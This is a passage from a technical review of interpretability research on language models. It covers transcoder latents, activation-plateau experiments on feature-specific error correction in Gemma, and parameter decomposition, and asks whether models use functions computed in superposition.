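Researchers who work with dictionaries accept many of these problems but dispute how much they matter. Olah divides the objections into failures of faithfulness, where the transcoder describes a mechanism that the layer does not have, and failures of simplicity, where the description is correct but longer than necessary. Splitting a circle into 57 latents may be only a failure of simplicity. He is more concerned about faithfulness, though he notes that a transcoder must predict the layer's true output after a single nonlinear step, which limits how far its mechanisms can differ from the layer's.

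This is a good defence of transcoders as a tool for tracing circuits, but it does not show that the number of latents matches the number of functions. A description can be accurate in every detail and still list far more latents than there are functions. Leask also advises researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task, which implies that no size is the correct one.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Heap and colleagues also do not claim that dictionaries fail to capture what training adds.

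However many latents the dictionary has, the dedicated latents for two-word phrases are still a reason to think that several neurons together contribute to detecting such a phrase. Showing that the layer computes this function would still require checking that a linear bypass cannot replace the latent and that a dictionary for a layer with random weights does not contain an equally good one.

It is still undecided whether such functions outnumber the neurons. The largest Gemma transcoder has 22,000 recurring latents, about two per neuron. But recurrence does not rule out features passing through the layer, combinations of simpler features, slices of a circle or memorised passages, since all of these can reappear when the transcoder is trained again on the same text. If slightly more than half of the 22,000 were of these kinds, the rest would not outnumber the neurons.

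## Do language models use the functions that can be read from them?

Language models use some of the functions that can be read from them, since changing a direction inside a model can change its output in the way the direction's meaning predicts. It is much less clear whether models use functions computed by shared neurons. A 2026 perturbation study found modest signs of the error correction that shared computation over several layers would need, but the results could have other explanations. The most thorough attempt to split a language model's weights into separately used pieces found fewer pieces than the model has MLP neurons.

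### What a test of use needs

Suppose a layer computes the AND of two features, a and b, and a probe can read it. Deleting a from the text would switch the AND off, but it would also change everything else that depends on a. A sound test of whether the model uses the AND keeps the text and the layer's input fixed and edits the layer's output along the direction that carries the AND. The experimenter must also predict the effect beforehand. For example, if the AND detects "social security", adding its direction should make "number" or "benefits" more likely. A general rise in the loss would show only that the edit did damage.

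The test also needs a comparison with other edits of the same size. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, dictionaries with output directions fixed at random values reached most of the score of fully trained ones.

The size of the edit matters too. Later layers barely respond to a small change to the activations in any direction, which researchers call an activation plateau, so an edit without effect may be too small. A very large edit can produce activations that never occur on real text. Experimenters should therefore try a range of sizes.

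Even a successful edit of this kind shows only that later layers use the direction. It doesn't show that the edited layer computed the feature, because a layer that only passes a feature on also represents it as a direction. Testing whether neurons compute the feature together requires editing the neurons themselves.

### Edits to transcoder latents

Circuit tracing uses transcoders to draw a graph of which latents influence which others on a single prompt. The graph describes a substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions in the original model. They suppress or amplify groups of latents by changing the original layers' outputs along the latents' output directions, then check whether later latents and the model's output change as the graph predicts. Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's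 capital.

Testing in the original model is essential because the substitute can behave very differently. The cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only about half of a set of prompts chosen to be hard. The researchers also need a readable graph to make predictions, and they did not have one for the scrambled malware request. Successful edits support the explanation of the prompts on which they were made, but their success rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary text.

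A graph can also mispredict the effect of an edit if it estimates influence from gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that these estimates are inaccurate when attention is saturated. If a head puts 99.9 percent of its attention on one token, a small change in that token's score moves the attention by only about a thousandth of the change. The score's estimated influence is therefore tiny, even though removing the score could redirect the head completely.

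Training the substitute to match the model's final output doesn't remove the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with their own method, which splits the model's weights. Their method lost its clear advantage when both were trained on the same objectives, but the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on and did worse on others. Such overfitting would be expected if a substitute can reach the right output by steps the model doesn't take.

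None of these edits tests whether functions share neurons. A transcoder latent's output direction lies in the residual stream, so the edit does not show which neurons normally produce it or what else those neurons do.

### Do models correct errors feature by feature?

If neurons share functions, interference accumulates from layer to layer, so the deep constructions of Hänni and colleagues include layers that clean it up. Such a layer must preserve changes along feature directions and damp changes along other directions.

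Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this difference in sensitivity. In their main experiment, they took the activation at the last token of a five-token text, at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, and rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then measured how far the activation moved at layer 40, the second-to-last layer. The edge of the plateau is the angle at which this movement passed a threshold. They took the median movement over 30 texts and set the threshold at half of the largest movement that the weaker of two directions could produce.

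The main comparison is between two single directions and their mixtures. Let r₁ and r₂ be the pushes needed to leave the plateau along each direction alone, and let x and y be the two parts of a mixed push that just leaves it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the curve

(x/r₁)ᵖ + (y/r₂)ᵖ = 1.

When p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and mixtures work as well as single directions. When p is above 2, the curve bulges beyond that ellipse, so a mixture must go further before the later layers respond. As p approaches infinity, the curve approaches a rectangle, and the later layers respond only when one of the two parts passes its own threshold.

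The study used six kinds of directions. Contrastive directions are average differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and cover 33 concepts, including wealth, verb tense and programming languages. The second kind came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, and the third from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The controls were random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (PCA), and average differences in activations between randomly paired texts. The last control has the same statistics as a contrastive direction but does not represent a shared concept.

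| Directions | Mean p (95 percent interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6 percent |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1 percent |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6 percent |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3 percent |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5 percent |
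| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3 percent |

The last column is calculated from the fitted curve, which puts the edge for an even mixture 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far out as an ellipse would. The difference between candidate features and controls is consistent but small. If the two directions were fully independent, the edge would be 41 percent farther out than the ellipse's.

The contrastive result held in five other models and with other layers, texts and measures of the response, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. They also steered Gemma along the wealth and gender directions together and got completions about poor women. This shows that later layers use these directions, though they note that it does not prove the directions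 are features.

They checked the method on a small network with 1,024 neurons that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features. Along the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, it was 2.3 to 2.6. The value of 2.3 in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of features with a higher exponent. The network's weights were random, with only two scale factors fitted, so this test validates the measurement but doesn't show what training produces.

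### Other readings of the exponent

A quadratic response, which gives p = 2, cannot favour features over mixtures in general. For two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, the responses to the mixtures (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2 have the same sum as the responses to d₁ and d₂, so the two pairs get the same response on average. Error correction of the kind Hänni and colleagues describe therefore needs a non-quadratic response.

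The experiment also swept from d₁ to d₂ only through their sum, never through their difference, so it could not rule out a quadratic response with a slight tilt. For example, x² + y² − 0.22xy = 1 in rescaled coordinates bulges outwards in the measured quarter by as much as a curve with p = 2.4. The two curves differ by at most about 1 percent, which is less than the 1.2 percent average error of the published fit for wealth and gender. Tilts in random directions would leave the median exponent near 2, so a tilt could explain a higher median only if most pairs of concepts tilt the same way. There is no obvious reason why they should, and sweeping through both the sum and the difference would settle the question.

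An exponent above 2 would also not show that features outnumber dimensions. In a layer with one neuron per feature, each computing ReLU(x − 1), a push of slightly more than 1 along one feature activates its neuron, while a push along an even mixture of two features must exceed about 1.41 to activate either neuron. The exponent is then as high as it can be, even though no features share a neuron. The 33 contrastive directions could all be at right angles in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. The study therefore supports a condition that shared computation over several layers would need, but that networks without sharing can also meet.

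Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest two other possible explanations for plateaus. Training may produce a general robustness for other reasons, or the model may tend to return unusual activations to the region where ordinary ones lie. Either could happen without the model correcting individual features. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for directions with the highest exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so they consider p > 2 necessary but not sufficient.

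The experiment also spans most of the model's depth, so it cannot show which layers flatten the response, or whether MLP neurons or attention do it.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition, which splits weight matrices into pieces, tests whether the model uses a mechanism as part of finding it. A piece counts as important on an input only if the model's output depends on it, and the other pieces must be removable, fully or partly and in any combination, without substantially changing the output.

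Braun and colleagues introduced an early version of the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It aims for the shortest description of the pieces used on each input. In the simplest case, describing each active piece takes log₂ C bits to pick it out of C pieces, plus α bits for its strength. The value of α sets how finely the method divides the network. With α = 0, all the pieces would merge into a single piece, which would be the whole network.

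According to Bushnaq and colleagues, decomposition methods recover the known mechanisms of toy networks, including ones that work on features stored in superposition. Testing these methods on computation in superposition has been harder. Braun and colleagues designed the network with 50 neurons and 100 ReLU functions as a test case, but its original form probably did not compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim propose their fourth-power version as a replacement because they could identify its codewords and swap one for another. In July 2026 they listed testing the methods on it as future work.

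One difficulty is that the method can merge several functions into one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hand-built network that runs 64 small circuits, one at a time, in layers of 21 neurons. Groups of eight circuits share the same neurons on one side of a weight matrix. If all eight circuits write to the same neurons u and read from different directions v₁ to v₈, their weights add up to the single product u(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ, so the method may count them as one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that encourages pieces to split if they are important too often. Even so, some pieces still seemed to handle two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the activation.

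The second difficulty is that unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add noise of +0.001 or −0.001 to an output. The total noise is typically about 0.1, but an adversary that removes only the circuits with negative noise raises it to about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that requiring full robustness would rule out valid accounts of networks that compute in superposition, so their adversary must choose the same removals for a whole batch of texts.

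### More pieces than neurons?

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer language model. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons.

| Layer | MLP neurons | Pieces in use, all six matrices | Pieces important per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 3,072 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 12,288 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

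The totals for layers 0 and 3 exceed the number of neurons, but they include pieces from four attention matrices. In layer 1, the attention matrices account for 386 pieces, and the two MLP matrices together have the other 462, about one for every seven neurons. No layer in these results shows more separate MLP mechanisms than neurons.

This count depends less on the experimenter's choices than a count of latents does. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use, by a slightly different criterion, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly every latent they were given. The number of pieces still depends on other settings. For example, a weaker penalty on frequent pieces gives fewer pieces, each with several meanings.

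A low count of pieces does not rule out computation in superposition. In Newgas's network, the input weights could split into 100 pieces, one per input, although the layer makes 4,950 ANDs readable. Pieces of the output matrix are more informative because each one writes a weighted sum of the neurons in one direction, so it is in effect a readout that the model uses. More than 3,072 such pieces would be strong evidence for shared computation if each were necessary on its own inputs and could not be reduced to a few neurons. Layer 1 has at most 462, though Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their decomposition of that layer is somewhat pathological.

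The decomposition also misses much of what the model does. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training compute. The decomposition may well miss rare functions, which are the most likely to share neurons. Removing pieces labeled unimportant can also change the model's predictions. In an adversarial search for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320.

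Some individual pieces pass tests of whether the model uses them. Removing one query piece in layer 1 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing one piece by hand. These results concern particular pieces and do not show whether MLP neurons are shared.

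Another measurement in the same paper comes closer to answering this question. For each pair of pieces in an MLP's input matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied how much the two pieces connect to the same neurons by how often they are strongly active together. Most of the products in layer 0 were small. A product could be small because the pieces connect to separate neurons, or because they share neurons but are rarely active together, as computation in superposition predicts. Reporting the two factors separately would distinguish these cases.

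### Removing an XOR

Neither Marks nor the commenters who tried other models removed an XOR direction and measured the effect on the output, so their results leave open whether LLaMA-2-13B uses the XOR of has_alice and has_not. It is easy to reverse the XOR without changing either original feature, by subtracting 2AB·t_ab from the average activation, μ + A·t_a + B·t_b + AB·t_ab. But it is hard to predict how the output should change, since nobody knows what a model would use this XOR for.

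Truth and negation make a better test. For a sentence saying that a city is or is not in a country, truth is the XOR of negation and whether the city and country match. An experimenter could reverse the truth direction in a middle layer, leave the match and negation directions unchanged, and ask the model whether the statement is true. If later layers use the computed result, the answer should reverse, but the model's answer to whether the sentence contains "not" should stay the same. If later layers recompute truth from the match and the negation, neither answer should change. Random edits of equal size would show how often an answer flips just because the activation has moved.
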